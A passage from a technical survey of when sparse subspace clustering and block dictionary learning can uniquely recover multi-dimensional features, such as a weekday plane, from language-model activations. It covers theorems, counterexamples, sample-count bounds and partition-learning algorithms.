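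They then varied the affinity, using three 20-dimensional subspaces of R^40. Two were perpendicular, and the third was tilted between them, so every point was also a combination of points from other subspaces. At a maximum normalised affinity of 0.9, with 65 points per subspace, the method found the right number of subspaces and made no clustering errors. The tilted subspace was this close to only one of the other two, with principal angles between about 17 and 35 degrees; its normalised affinity with the other was 0.44. The density ρ in this experiment is 3.25, the number of points per subspace divided by the dimension b = 20, whereas the theorems count one extra point per subspace. For this density the theorem would require an affinity below 0.0064.

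Another test used 20 random subspaces of R^50, each with four times as many points as dimensions. The subspace detection property held only for dimensions below about 10, but the eigenvalue gap gave the correct number of subspaces up to dimension 25.

The method can also work on real data that fall outside its guarantees. Elhamifar and Vidal clustered tracked points in 155 videos, each with two or three moving objects. The tracks of points on one rigid object lie close to a subspace of at most four dimensions. The smallest principal angles between these subspaces were always below 10 degrees, while their condition requires more than 60 degrees for a four-dimensional subspace. A version of the method that allows for noise and shifted subspaces misclassified 2.18% of the points on average, compared with 2.56% for the best competing method.

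Small angles between subspaces cause errors when the data are hard enough. In simulations with three four-dimensional subspaces of R^50, each inside the sum of the other two, both neighbours and clusters were correct once the angle and the number of points were large enough. At small angles, adding points made the clustering worse because it added wrong edges.

### From correct neighbours to correct clusters

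The subspace detection property guarantees that no edge joins points in different subspaces, but not that the points within one subspace are all connected. If they fall into two groups with no edge between them, the graph has too many components, and spectral clustering may split the subspace.

*Graph Connectivity in Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Nasihatkon and Hartley, 2011) proves that the points of a two- or three-dimensional subspace are always connected, under assumptions that make the question well defined. For subspaces of more than three dimensions, it gives a counterexample and shows that even points in generic position can be disconnected. Elhamifar and Vidal report that the points of each subspace were always connected in their experiments, so disconnection may be uncommon in practice.

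Repeated directions can disconnect the graph even when all the points lie in one plane. Suppose the data contain many points for each day of the week that differ only in strength. After scaling, all the Tuesdays are identical, so one Tuesday can be written as another with a coefficient of 1. Writing it in terms of Friday and Saturday takes coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1.11, so the method, which minimizes this sum, chooses the other Tuesday. Each day then links only to itself, and the graph has seven components. The polynomial method has the same difficulty, since it can find seven lines instead of the plane. If the points for each day vary slightly in direction, some edges between days return, but their weights are small.

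Elhamifar and Vidal suggest adding a penalty that favours using the same neighbours for different points. Its weight should be small, because on its own the penalty can connect different subspaces. In their example of three lines in a plane, it joins all three for a wide range of angles.

Extra edges help connectivity but are more likely to be wrong. Chen, Li and Gu (2017) demonstrate this in *Active Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Subspace Clustering*, using a faster variant that chooses neighbours greedily, one at a time. On noisy points from three independent subspaces of R^120, the clustering error fell and then rose as each point chose more neighbours. Setting the number of neighbours to about a third of the subspace dimension worked well. A few wrong edges do little harm if they are weak, so the subspace detection property is not necessary for correct clusters either.

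### Subspaces that miss the origin

An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin. If every activation also contains the same constant vector, the weekday circle lies in a shifted plane. One could treat this plane as part of a three-dimensional linear subspace, but that can merge different features. For example, the lines x = −1 and x = 1 in a plane each span the whole plane.

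Elhamifar and Vidal instead require the coefficients for each point to sum to 1, which is equivalent to appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every point before running the linear method. Li, You and Vidal (2018), in *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering*, call L affine subspaces affinely independent if the smallest affine subspace containing them all has dimension equal to the sum of their dimensions plus L − 1. Two lines in R^3 are affinely independent if they neither meet nor run parallel. If the subspaces are affinely independent, and the points in each subspace still span it when any one of them is left out, then every point's neighbours lie in its own subspace.

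A weaker condition is enough for points in the interior of the convex hull of their own group. All their optimal solutions are correct if and only if their affine subspace does not meet the convex hull of the points from the other subspaces. Coefficients that sum to 1 have an l1 norm of at least 1, and an interior point attains this minimum with nonnegative coefficients on its own group, which can all be positive. Such dense solutions connect the group, which removes the connectivity problem, but a solver may return a sparser solution.

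The corners of a group's convex hull do not have this advantage. Writing a corner in terms of other points in its group requires a negative coefficient, so the absolute values of the coefficients sum to more than 1. If the corner lies inside the convex hull of the rest of the data, points from several groups can produce it with a sum of exactly 1, so the points chosen always include some from other groups. Li and colleagues argue that corners are a small fraction of a large Gaussian sample. For a circular feature of constant strength, however, every point is a corner, no matter how many points there are. The result for interior points therefore does not apply to the weekday vectors unless their strength varies.

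Clustering can be correct even when some points have wrong neighbours. Li and colleagues placed four points on each of two parallel lines in a plane, and the clustering was correct even though the four end points had wrong neighbours.

### Activations that sum several features

All these guarantees assume that each point lies in one of the subspaces to be found. An activation from text that mentions Tuesday usually contains other features too, and the sum of the weekday feature's contribution and another feature's contribution lies in neither feature's subspace.

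If the other contributions are the same in every activation, the weekday vectors lie in a shifted plane, and the affine method applies. If they vary but are small, they act as noise. Soltanolkotabi and Candès took points from ten 20-dimensional subspaces of R^50, added random noise of up to 0.4 times each point's length, and still found the right number of subspaces. But another active feature can contribute as much as the weekday does, and its contribution has its own structure.

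The theorems still apply if one treats each sum of k blocks as a subspace to be found, as with the polynomials. Choosing two of 1,000 planes gives 499,500 such sums. Writing a general point in terms of others from the same sum takes at least five points per sum, or about 2.5 million activations. With ten active planes there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sums, and most activations in any realistic data set would be the only ones with their set of active blocks.

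The sums are also close together. Two sums that share all but one of their k active blocks have a normalised affinity of at least √((k − 1)/k), which is 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.95 for k = 10. These two sums are neither independent nor disjoint, so only the geometric condition could guarantee correct neighbours.

Even correct clusters would group activations by their whole set of active features, so recovering the weekday plane V_1 would take a further step, such as intersecting V_1 + V_2 with V_1 + V_3, which gives exactly V_1 if the three planes are independent. If activations link to others that share only some of their features, chains of links can connect the whole data set. Clustering the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, instead of the activations, avoids the problem to the extent that each direction belongs to a single feature.

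## When a learned block dictionary is unique

Block dictionary learning fits sums of several contributions directly, without clustering the activations first. The researcher looks for a matrix B with G blocks of b atoms each, such that every activation is a linear combination of atoms from at most k blocks. Even if B reproduces all the data exactly, its blocks could still differ from those of the unknown dictionary A that generated the data. Kong and Lucey give conditions under which the blocks of A and B must span the same subspaces.

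### The theorem

Let A have blocks A_1, …, A_G with spans V_1, …, V_G, let B have blocks B_1, …, B_G with spans W_1, …, W_G, and let k be less than G. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- A sends different k-block-sparse coefficient vectors to different activations.
- For every k-block-sparse z there is a k-block-sparse z' with Az = Bz'.

It concludes that there are a permutation π of the block numbers and invertible b × b matrices M_1, …, M_G such that

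A_g = B_π(g) M_g for every g.

We can write this as A = B(P ⊗ I_b)M, where P is the G × G permutation matrix for π and M is block-diagonal with diagonal blocks M_1, …, M_G. The factor P ⊗ I_b replaces each 1 in P with the b × b identity and each 0 with a b × b block of zeros, so it moves whole blocks. This relation is block equivalence, so V_g and W_π(g) are the same subspace.

Rewriting Bz' in terms of A gives a k-block-sparse representation of the activation Az, and by the first assumption its coefficients must be z. So z'_π(g) = M_g z_g, and block π(g) of B also contributes the same vector as block g of A.

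The first assumption, that any 2k blocks are independent, is also the uniqueness condition for a known dictionary. The three planes in R^4 show why the theorem needs it. When two planes are active, the possible sums fill R^4. The same is true for any other three planes, any two of which meet only at zero, so the data can't distinguish one set of planes from another. The theorem assumes nothing about B beyond the number and size of its blocks. The problem is harder when block sizes are unknown or unequal.

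### The proof

For a set S of k blocks, let V_S be the sum of the subspaces V_g with g in S, and define W_T in the same way for B.

First, V_S lies inside a single W_T. Every vector in V_S has a representation with k blocks of B, so it lies in some W_T. There are only "G choose k" sets T, so finitely many subspaces V_S ∩ W_T cover V_S. But finitely many proper subspaces cannot cover a real vector space, because each has zero volume in it. Khare (2008), in *Vector spaces as unions of proper subspaces*, notes that even countably many cannot. So one of the intersections is all of V_S, and that W_T contains V_S.

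Second, the two spans are equal. The k blocks in S are independent, so V_S has dimension kb. W_T is spanned by only kb atoms, so its dimension cannot be larger, and V_S = W_T.

Third, different sets S lead to different sets T. If S and S' led to the same T, V_S would equal V_S'. A block in S but not in S' would lie in the sum of the k blocks in S', which contradicts the independence of any 2k blocks. Since A and B have the same number of sets of k blocks, every W_T is some V_S. In particular, any k blocks of B are independent.

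Fourth, the same matching holds for sets of k − 1 blocks. Let R index k − 1 blocks of B, and take two different blocks p and q outside R. Let S and S' be the sets of blocks of A that match R ∪ {p} and R ∪ {q}. Then W_R lies in both V_S and V_S'. Any vector in both spans has one representation on S and one on S'. By the first assumption these are identical, so they use only blocks that S and S' share. Hence W_R lies in V_(S∩S'). Since W_R has dimension (k − 1)b, and S and S' share at most k − 1 blocks, they share exactly k − 1 and W_R = V_(S∩S'). Different sets R again give different spans, so the matching is one-to-one.

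Repeating the fourth step narrows the matching to single blocks. Then A_g and B_π(g) are bases of the same b-dimensional subspace, and the matrix M_g converts one into the other.

Kong and Lucey take this descent from a proof for single atoms. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, illustrate it with three atoms, two active at a time, and the same example works for blocks. Let V_i and W_i be the spans of block i in A and B, and suppose V_1 + V_2 = W_2 + W_3, V_1 + V_3 = W_1 + W_2, and V_2 + V_3 = W_1 + W_3. The first two equations share V_1 on the left and W_2 on the right, so V_1 = W_2. Likewise, V_2 = W_3 and V_3 = W_1.

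### The published argument for one active block

For k = 1, Kong and Lucey use a shorter argument that has a gap. They take two atoms from the same block of A and a one-block code in B for each. The sum of the atoms also uses only one block of A, so by assumption it has a one-block code in B. They infer that this code equals the sum of the atoms' codes, and hence that both atoms use the same block of B. But this code and the sum of the atoms' codes only have to produce the same activation. They could differ in up to three blocks, so the inference needs B to be one-to-one on combinations of three blocks, which Kong and Lucey do not assume.

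The three planes in R^4 show that the inference can fail. Let A have the blocks {e1, e2}, {e3, e4} and {e1 + e3, e2 + e4}, and let B have

- B_1 = {e1, e3}
- B_2 = {e2, e4}
- B_3 = {e1 + e2, e3 + e4}

In each block of A, the first atom lies in the first plane of B, the second atom in the second plane, and their sum in the third. So these nine vectors all have one-block codes in B, although no plane of B is a plane of A. Atoms and their sums are therefore not enough to rule out B.

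The theorem is still true for k = 1, because its second assumption covers every vector in each plane. The vector e1 + 2e2, for example, lies in no plane of B. The covering argument closes the gap by using all these vectors, but the argument Kong and Lucey use for general k also works for k = 1. They colour each point in a grid of coefficient values by the blocks that B uses for it. Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any colouring of a large enough grid, gives two values for each coefficient such that all combinations of them have the same colour. Subtracting two combinations that differ in a single coefficient leaves a multiple of one atom, so every atom of the chosen blocks lies in the same W_T. Their result for larger k does not depend on the faulty step, because they have already shown that the spans are equal in that case.

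The covering lemma requires an infinite field. *On linear version of an elementary group theory result* (2019) gives a counterexample over the field with two elements, where a plane is the union of its three lines. The plane's only nonzero vectors are two basis vectors and their sum, the same combinations that do not determine the planes above.

### How many activations are enough

A researcher has finitely many activations, so she cannot check every combination of blocks. Counting can replace the covering lemma. Suppose the data include more than

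(kb − 1) × "G choose k"

points of V_S in general position, meaning that any kb of them are linearly independent. B assigns each point to one of "G choose k" supports. If every support received at most kb − 1 of the points, there would be too few places for them all, so some support T receives at least kb. Those points span V_S, so W_T contains V_S and, by dimension, equals it. If the data include enough points for every S, the rest of the proof applies unchanged.

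| Blocks G | Block size b | Active blocks k | Supports | Points per support | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,097 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 161,700 | 808,501 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 2 | 8,386,560 | 25,159,681 | 2.1 × 10^14 |

With one active atom, a single example of each atom is enough, because one point determines a line through the origin. Determining a plane takes two of its points in the same block of B. If B has 4,096 blocks, it takes 4,097 points from the plane to guarantee that two of them fall in the same block.

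The seven weekdays are far fewer than the 4,097 examples needed. They are in general position because no two are parallel, but an alternative dictionary may put them in seven different blocks. Stronger or weaker examples of the same day again do not help.

Even a small dictionary can have such a rival. Suppose seven circular features each have seven values, and only one feature is active at a time. Let r_1, …, r_7 be the weekday vectors, written as pairs of coordinates. Assign each feature i a unit vector (s_i, t_i), with no two of these vectors parallel, and let its j-th value be the vector (s_i r_j, t_i r_j) in R^4. The seven features then lie on circles in seven planes that meet only at zero. But for each j, the j-th values of all seven features also lie in one plane, the set of all (s r_j, t r_j). These seven weekday planes form a rival dictionary, with one block for the Mondays of all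 the features, another for the Tuesdays, and so on. It fits all 49 points as well as the true dictionary does. An eighth value for every feature would rule it out, consistent with the bound.

### Why fewer points usually suffice

The bound covers the worst arrangement of points, so it is sufficient but not necessary. For the three planes in R^4, nine points are enough if they are split as four, three and two. Two of the four points in the first plane must share a block of B, so that block is the first plane. That leaves two blocks for the three points in the second plane, so the second plane is also a block of B. The last two points determine the third. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* describes the same pattern for three single atoms in R^3, with two active at a time. Nine points can have exactly two decompositions when three points lie in the span of each pair of atoms,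 but a split of four, three and two gives a unique decomposition.

Three points per plane are also enough if no two points are parallel and three points lie in a common plane only when they come from the same block of A. A plane of B that is not a plane of A then contains at most two data points. If u planes of A were missing from B, their points, at least 3u in total, would have to fit into u other planes of B, which hold at most 2u, so no plane is missing. For 4,096 planes, this requires 12,288 points instead of 16.8 million. Points drawn at random from planes that meet only at zero satisfy both conditions with probability one. The weekdays then provide more than enough points for their own plane, provided the other features have at least three values each and both conditions hold.

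*Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Silva, Chen and colleagues, 2011) uses a condition of this kind, with b + 1 points per block. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* objects to a similar condition for single atoms, which is not restrictive in practice but "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". Checking such a condition directly for 12,288 points would mean testing about 3.1 × 10^11 triples.

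### Supports that never occur

The proof needs data from every set of k blocks, but real features do not occur in every combination. Let e1 and e2 span the weekday plane, and let e3 and e4 span an hour-of-the-day plane. Suppose texts mention an hour only together with a weekday, as in "Tuesday at noon", although weekdays also occur with other features. An activation with both has the form (p, q), where p holds the weekday coordinates and q the hour coordinates.

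A rival dictionary can replace the hour plane by the plane of e1 + e3 and e2 + e4, and leave all other blocks as they are. It writes the activation as

(p, q) = (p − q, 0) + (q, q).

Both dictionaries use two blocks, and no number of these activations can distinguish them, but they divide an activation between the blocks differently. On a Monday with q = (1, 0), for example, the rival assigns nothing to the weekday plane because p and q cancel. A single activation containing the hour and some third feature, but no weekday, could rule out the rival.

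The same substitution works whenever another block h is active every time block g is, because tilting V_g towards V_h does not change V_g + V_h. The observed supports can therefore determine every block only if, for each block g, the supports that contain g have no other block in common. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, call this the singleton intersection property. They prove that it is sufficient for single atoms when each atom also occurs in the same number r of supports, A is one-to-one on the union of any two of these supports, and each support has enough points.

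The property can hold with few supports. Arrange the G blocks in a ring and let only neighbours be active together, so that k = 2 and r = 2. For 4,096 blocks this gives 4,096 supports instead of 8.4 million. Garfinkle and Hillar's counting argument extends to blocks as follows. Given enough points, the span of each neighbouring pair in A equals the span of some pair in B. No block of B can belong to three of these pairs in B, because the three corresponding pairs in A share no block and their spans meet only at zero. The G pairs in B have 2G places for G blocks, so each block belongs to exactly two pairs. It therefore lies in the intersection of the two corresponding spans of A, and since it is not zero, that intersection must be a single block V_g. The number of points per pair remains 25,159,681 for planes, because B may still use any of its 8.4 million pairs. The total number of points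 falls from 2.1 × 10^14 to about 10^11.

With fewer supports, the dictionary A can be unique even when some of its representations are not. Garfinkle and Hillar arrange six atoms, e1, …, e5 and v = e1 + e3 + e5, in a ring and use neighbouring pairs as the supports. The vector v − e5 combines two neighbours, v and e5, but it also equals e1 + e3. The dictionary is still determined, because e1 and e3 are not neighbours and so the data never include general combinations of them.

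Their theorem also covers a rival dictionary with too many atoms. If A has m atoms, B has m + e, and (m + e)(r − 1) < mr, then at least m − (r − 1)e atoms of A appear in B, up to order and scale. For example, if A has 100 atoms in a ring and B has 110, at least 90 of A's atoms appear in B. This matters in practice because researchers usually don't know how many features there are.

### Single atoms

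When each block is a single atom, block equivalence reduces to reordering and rescaling the atoms, the same ambiguity as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. Their theorem was the first to assume nothing about the rival dictionary except its size. They use k × "G choose k" points in general position for each support, slightly more than the bound above requires. For 100 atoms with three active at a time, that is about 7.8 × 10^10 points in total. They describe this as a drastic improvement on an earlier bound that relied on Ramsey theory.

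Drawing the points at random reduces the number needed much further. With k + 1 random points from each support, the dictionary is unique with probability one. In the same example, that is 646,800 points. The proof is similar to the one for three points per plane. Any k + 1 random points are dependent only if they all have the same support, so a wrong span in B can contain at most k of them.

If the dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions, which rules out superposition, the number of points required no longer includes the combinatorial factor. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves that the dictionary is unique if every hyperplane spanned by all but one of the r atoms contains more than r(r − 2)/(r − k) points, any r − 1 of them linearly independent. With ten atoms and five active in each point (r = 10, k = 5), each hyperplane needs 17 points. One point can count towards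 five hyperplanes, so the total must be at least 34, compared with 1,512 for random points on every support.

### Compressed and noisy data

Silva and colleagues study the case where each signal has one active block and the researcher records only a few linear measurements of it, using different measurement matrices for different signals. They prove that the blocks and coefficients can be recovered with high probability, up to the same block equivalence as in Kong and Lucey's theorem. Their method first finds signals that share a block by exhaustive search, then fills in the missing measurements using the fact that b-dimensional data form a matrix of rank b. If all signals are measured with the same matrix, and it has fewer than n rows, some directions are never measured, so recovery needs further restrictions on the dictionary.

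One of their conditions requires the ordinary spark to exceed 2b, even though only one block is active, so it depends on the basis within each block. The three planes in R^4 satisfy it only after the change of basis that raises their spark from 3 to 5, while the block theorem applies to them in both bases.

With noise, B can match the data only approximately. For single atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the error in the recovered atoms is at most a constant times the error in reproducing the data, if the latter is small enough. The constant depends on the angles between spans and on how well spread the coefficients are, and is generally impractical to compute. Their simulations with small sets of supports suggest that far fewer points are usually enough, because the probability that the counting argument succeeds quickly approached one with a small fraction of the points needed for the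 guarantee.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if two trained autoencoders reproduce the same activations with small error, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree under further assumptions, including that the codes are least-squares fits on their supports. The proof matches each support of the first autoencoder with a support of the second that can represent the same activations. It also replaces exact independence with a volume argument. Points close to a smaller subspace fill little volume, so any set of codes with more volume than that contains k points that are far from dependent. The result covers autoencoders whose features are single directions, so it does not by itself show that two block autoencoders would learn the same weekday plane.

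## Learning the grouping of atoms when it is unknown

Kong and Lucey's uniqueness theorem assumes that the block size is known. A researcher studying a language model doesn't know it, because some features may be lines, others planes and others higher-dimensional subspaces. She has to learn both the atoms and how they are partitioned into blocks.

### Planes that are always active together

When hours occur only with weekdays, as in the earlier example, the data do not determine the hour plane V_2. Suppose now that weekdays also occur only with hours, so the weekday plane V_1 and the hour plane are always active together. One block of four atoms then describes their combined contributions as well as two blocks of two atoms do. Any other pair of planes that together span the four-dimensional space V_1 + V_2 also describes them equally well. Choosing a plane in four dimensions takes four numbers,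 so these pairs form a family with eight free parameters.

To determine how the atoms are grouped, the researcher needs either some texts that mention a day without an hour and others that mention an hour without a day, or an assumption about how the contributions vary.

### Why counting active blocks is not enough

One could choose the partition for which the activations use the fewest blocks in total. Let ω_g be the set of activations in which block g is active. Merging blocks g and h lowers the total by the size of ω_g ∩ ω_h, so merging never raises it. A single block containing every atom therefore attains the lowest total, and it spans everything the atoms span.

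A limit on the block size prevents this. Another remedy is a rank penalty, which charges each activation for the dimensions of the blocks it uses. For blocks of dimensions b_g and b_h, merging raises this charge by

b_g |ω_h \ ω_g| + b_h |ω_g \ ω_h|,

where ω_h \ ω_g contains the activations that use h but not g. On its own, this penalty never favours a merger. A description-length criterion combines the two charges. If naming an active block takes a bits and each of its coefficients takes c bits, a merger shortens the description when

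a |ω_g ∩ ω_h| > c (b_g |ω_h \ ω_g| + b_h |ω_g \ ω_h|).

Two single atoms should then merge if both are active in more than a fraction c/(a + c) of the activations that use either. With 4,096 blocks, a is 12 bits. The threshold is then 40% at 8 bits per coefficient and 57% at 16 bits, so the partition depends on the precision the researcher chooses.

### Two co-activation tables

Let u and v be the atoms of the weekday plane, with Monday at u. Let p and q be the atoms of the hour plane, with midnight at p and 6 a.m. at q. The table shows which atoms are active in two small data sets.

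| First set | Active atoms | Second set | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | u, v | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | u, v, p, q |
| Thursday | u, v | Thursday, 3 p.m. | u, v, p, q |
| Monday | u | Monday, 9 a.m. | u, p, q |
| 9 a.m. | p, q | Tuesday, midnight | u, v, p |
| 3 p.m. | p, q | Monday, midnight | u, p |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | u, v, p, q | Friday, 9 p.m. | u, v, p, q |

Each partition gives a total number of active blocks:

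| Partition | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Four single atoms | 13 | 20 |
| {u, v} and {p, q} | 7 | 12 |
| {u, p} and {v, q} | 11 | 11 |
| {u, q} and {v, p} | 11 | 12 |
| One block of four | 6 | 6 |

In the first set, a size limit of two is enough to recover the planes. The description-length criterion also selects the planes for any a between c/3 and 10c.

In the second set, the same limit leads to the wrong answer. The partition {u, p} and {v, q} has the lowest total because Monday at midnight uses only u and p. This advantage depends entirely on the choice of basis. After a small rotation of the atoms inside each plane, all four atoms are active in all six activations, and the three pairings tie at 12. The description-length criterion then always selects the single block of four, which needs the same 24 coefficients as each pairing but half as many block names.

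Even when every two atoms occur together in many samples, the samples may not determine the dictionary. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) gives an example of this for coefficients that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ambiguity comes from false directions whose inner product with each of two atoms is about 1/2 in absolute value. When both atoms are active, the false direction's inner product with the sample is close to 0 or ±1, as a true atom's would be. The samples do determine the dictionary if every three atoms occur together often enough and the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

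Conversely, the data can determine the atoms but not their grouping. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers atoms arranged in a square grid in which each row and each column forms one support. Suppose 16 separate features are arranged this way. With enough data, the atoms are unique. Grouping them by rows or by columns would be wrong because the features are separate, but with a limit of four atoms per group, either choice lowers the total number of active groups across the eight supports from 32 to 20.

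### Merging atoms and refitting blocks

Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar learn the atoms and the partition together in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*. They fix the number of atoms, the number k of active blocks and a maximum block size s, and try to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction. The starting dictionary comes from K-SVD, a standard algorithm for learning single atoms. Each round then has four steps:

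1. Treat every atom as its own block, and code each activation greedily with ks atoms, as many as k full blocks would contain.
2. Among the pairs of blocks whose combined size is at most s, merge the pair that is active together most often. Repeat until no pair fits within the limit. This is sparse agglomerative clustering.
3. Code the activations again with block orthogonal matching pursuit, using k of the new blocks for each.
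4. Update the blocks one at a time. For block g, take the activations that use it, subtract the contributions of all other blocks, and make what remains the columns of a matrix R. The leading left singular vectors of R become the new atoms, and the matching singular values and right singular vectors give the new coefficients.

Step 4, called block K-SVD, computes the best approximation to R whose rank is at most the number of atoms in the block. If R contains only weekday contributions from at least two different days, it has rank two, and the step recovers the weekday plane exactly. Updating one atom at a time can leave both atoms along the strongest direction of R and miss the second direction.

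Rosenblum and colleagues state that requiring orthonormal atoms makes this solution unique up to the order of the atoms. That is too strong, because the atoms can also be rotated within a block. If the seven days are equally frequent and equally strong, the two singular values are equal, and the decomposition can return any orthonormal basis of the plane.

Step 2 keeps merging blocks even when they have nothing in common. Rosenblum and colleagues allow this because each activation may still use k blocks, and larger blocks give it more atoms to reduce the error. Any two blocks of size s/2 or less would have merged, so the final partition has at most one such block. With s = 4, a dictionary of 30 planes would end up as 15 four-dimensional blocks. With s = 3, the method cannot return a dictionary in which several features are single directions.

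### Recovery in simulations

Rosenblum and colleagues tested the method on random dictionaries of 60 atoms in R^30, divided into 20 blocks of three. Each of 50 trials used 5,000 signals, each combining two randomly chosen blocks with uniformly distributed coefficients. They counted a learned block as correct if its distance from a true block was below 0.01, on a scale from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones.

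Without noise, the full method recovered 93% of the blocks. K-SVD and block updates with a partition fixed at the start both failed to recover the dictionary. The full method performed nearly as well as an oracle given the true dictionary and partition when there were up to three active blocks, but not with four or more.

When the noise had at least a tenth of the signal's power, K-SVD reconstructed the signals better than even the oracle did. The researchers conclude that data this noisy no longer have a block structure worth using. But K-SVD used eight coefficients per signal and the oracle used six, so part of K-SVD's advantage may come from fitting the noise.

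Rosenblum and colleagues also tested the clustering separately by supplying the true atoms. Without noise, it found the correct partition for up to five active blocks. With six, it failed even though the average number of active blocks still reached its lowest possible value. A low count therefore does not show that a partition is correct. Six is also the smallest k for which 2kb exceeds n, so some signals have several representations. But almost all random signals still have only one, and the researchers attribute the failure to the greedy coding in step 1.

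If the size limit s is too small, the method cannot form the larger blocks. If s is too large, step 1 uses too many atoms per signal, and the extra ones act as noise in the clustering. When the block sizes lie in a known range, Rosenblum and colleagues recommend using the smallest size as the number of atoms in step 1 and the largest as the limit on merging. In a dictionary with 12 blocks of three atoms and 12 of two, this worked better than using the largest size for both. In a dictionary of 30 blocks of two atoms, the method still recovered a considerable part of the blocks when the limit was wrongly set to three. Both tests favoured the method, because any two blocks together contain at least four atoms and so could not merge under a limit of three.

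All this evidence is experimental. A good recovery rate shows that the algorithm often finds the partition that generated the data, but it does not rule out other partitions that fit equally well.

### Incomplete data and blocks of unknown size

The uniqueness theorem of Silva and colleagues, for signals with one active block each, also covers blocks of unknown and unequal sizes. With complete data, the exhaustive search in its proof first finds pairs of signals that span only a line, then triples that span only a plane, and so on, removing the signals assigned at each stage. This works because the theorem assumes that signals from different blocks never fall into such a small subspace by chance. The search needs no size limit because it always takes the smallest subspace available. But like the polynomial method, it can split the weekday plane into seven lines.

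Their practical algorithm takes the partition from sparse agglomerative clustering instead of this search, again with a maximum size, and replaces the singular value decomposition with a least-squares fit to only the observed entries of each signal. They note that the one-block model is related to mixtures of factor analysers, which draw each point from one of several low-dimensional Gaussian distributions, but the algorithm doesn't use such a mixture to infer the number or size of the blocks. They prove that the fitting error converges, though not necessarily to its minimum, and the atoms may never converge.

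They used it with 256 atoms to fill in missing pixels in two photographs, after removing half the pixels. The photographs were cut into overlapping patches of 64 pixels. The table gives the accuracy as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better.

| Photograph | Maximum size 4 | Maximum size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara | 27.68 dB | 27.93 dB |
| House | 31.80 dB | 32.03 dB |

Doubling the maximum block size reduced the squared error by only about 5%, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to the right block size. With a maximum of eight, the 256 atoms formed 32 blocks on the Barbara image, and with a maximum of four they formed 64 on House. Every block had grown to the limit, so the block sizes reflect the maximum the researchers chose and were not estimated from the images.

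### Statistical independence as a size criterion

In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis determines the block sizes from the distribution of the data. He models each observation as an invertible matrix times a random vector with statistically independent parts. A part is irreducible if no invertible linear map separates a smaller independent part from the rest. If the data have finite covariance and no Gaussian part, the decomposition into irreducible parts is unique up to their order and an invertible map inside each. The sizes may differ, and they need not be known in advance because merging two parts would give a reducible one and splitting a part would give dependent pieces. Rotating independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance produces other independent coordinates, so the general theorem groups all Gaussian parts into one.

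The weekday plane is irreducible in this sense. If a linear map made its two coordinates independent, the seven days would form a rectangular grid. Seven is prime, so the grid would have a single row, but the days don't lie on a line.

Independence can also separate planes that are always active together. If every text mentions a day and an hour, and the hour doesn't depend on the day, the theorem recovers both planes. If both features instead occur only in the same 10% of texts, their contributions are independent within those texts but not across all texts, because each is zero exactly when the other is. Across all texts they therefore form one four-dimensional part, so the result depends on which texts the researcher includes.

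To estimate the partition, Theis computes matrices of fourth-order statistics that all become block-diagonal in the right coordinates. With noise, an exact test would put everything into one block, so he ignores entries below a threshold. He calls choosing this threshold non-trivial. In a test on 100 noisy artificial matrices with ten blocks of one to six dimensions, a threshold of 0.1 gave the correct block sizes.

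*Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, under a condition on the sources, independent subspaces can be recovered by first searching for independent single coordinates and then grouping the coordinates found. This holds even when the subspaces have different dimensions. When those dimensions are unknown, *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* suggests clustering the coordinates by how strongly they depend on one another.

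*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends identifiability to nonlinear mixtures of single sources and irreducible subspaces. Among other things, it assumes that the distribution of the grouped sources varies sufficiently across 2m + 1 values of an auxiliary variable, where m is the total dimension of the grouped sources. For two planes, m is 4, so the auxiliary variable would need nine values.

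Theis assumes an invertible matrix, which rules out superposition, so his theorem does not cover a language model in which features of unknown dimension are superposed and several are active at once. The theorems of Silva and colleagues and of Kong and Lucey do not cover this case either. Researchers who train block autoencoders on such models choose the block size themselves.

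## Which coordinates inside a block can be identified

Suppose the researcher now knows the weekday plane and the contribution that each mention of a day makes in it. She chooses two atoms as a basis for the plane and computes two coordinates for each contribution. A colleague who chooses different atoms gets different coordinates, because a change of basis inside a block changes the coordinates but not the contributions. They can agree on axes only if the distribution of the contributions, or outside information, favours some choices over others.

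### The symmetry criterion

Each contribution can be written as D_g z, where the atoms D_g are chosen so that the random vector z of b coordinates has a specified distribution P. Any other atoms for the same subspace have the form D_g M^(-1) for some invertible matrix M, and their coordinates are Mz. These coordinates also have distribution P exactly when M preserves P. The contributions therefore determine the coordinates up to the linear symmetries of P, which are the invertible linear maps that preserve it.

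A symmetry M of P also preserves its second moments. If C = E[zz^T] is finite and invertible, then MCM^T = C, so C^(-1/2) M C^(1/2) is an orthogonal matrix. When C is a multiple of the identity, every symmetry M is itself orthogonal.

If the researchers agree only on a family of distributions, M may also map one member of the family to another. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a general version of this criterion that also covers nonlinear models, and use it to compare two classical linear models. Factor analysis fixes z as a standard Gaussian, so M can be any rotation but cannot rescale the coordinates. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any independent non-Gaussian coordinates, which lets M reorder and rescale them but rules out most rotations.

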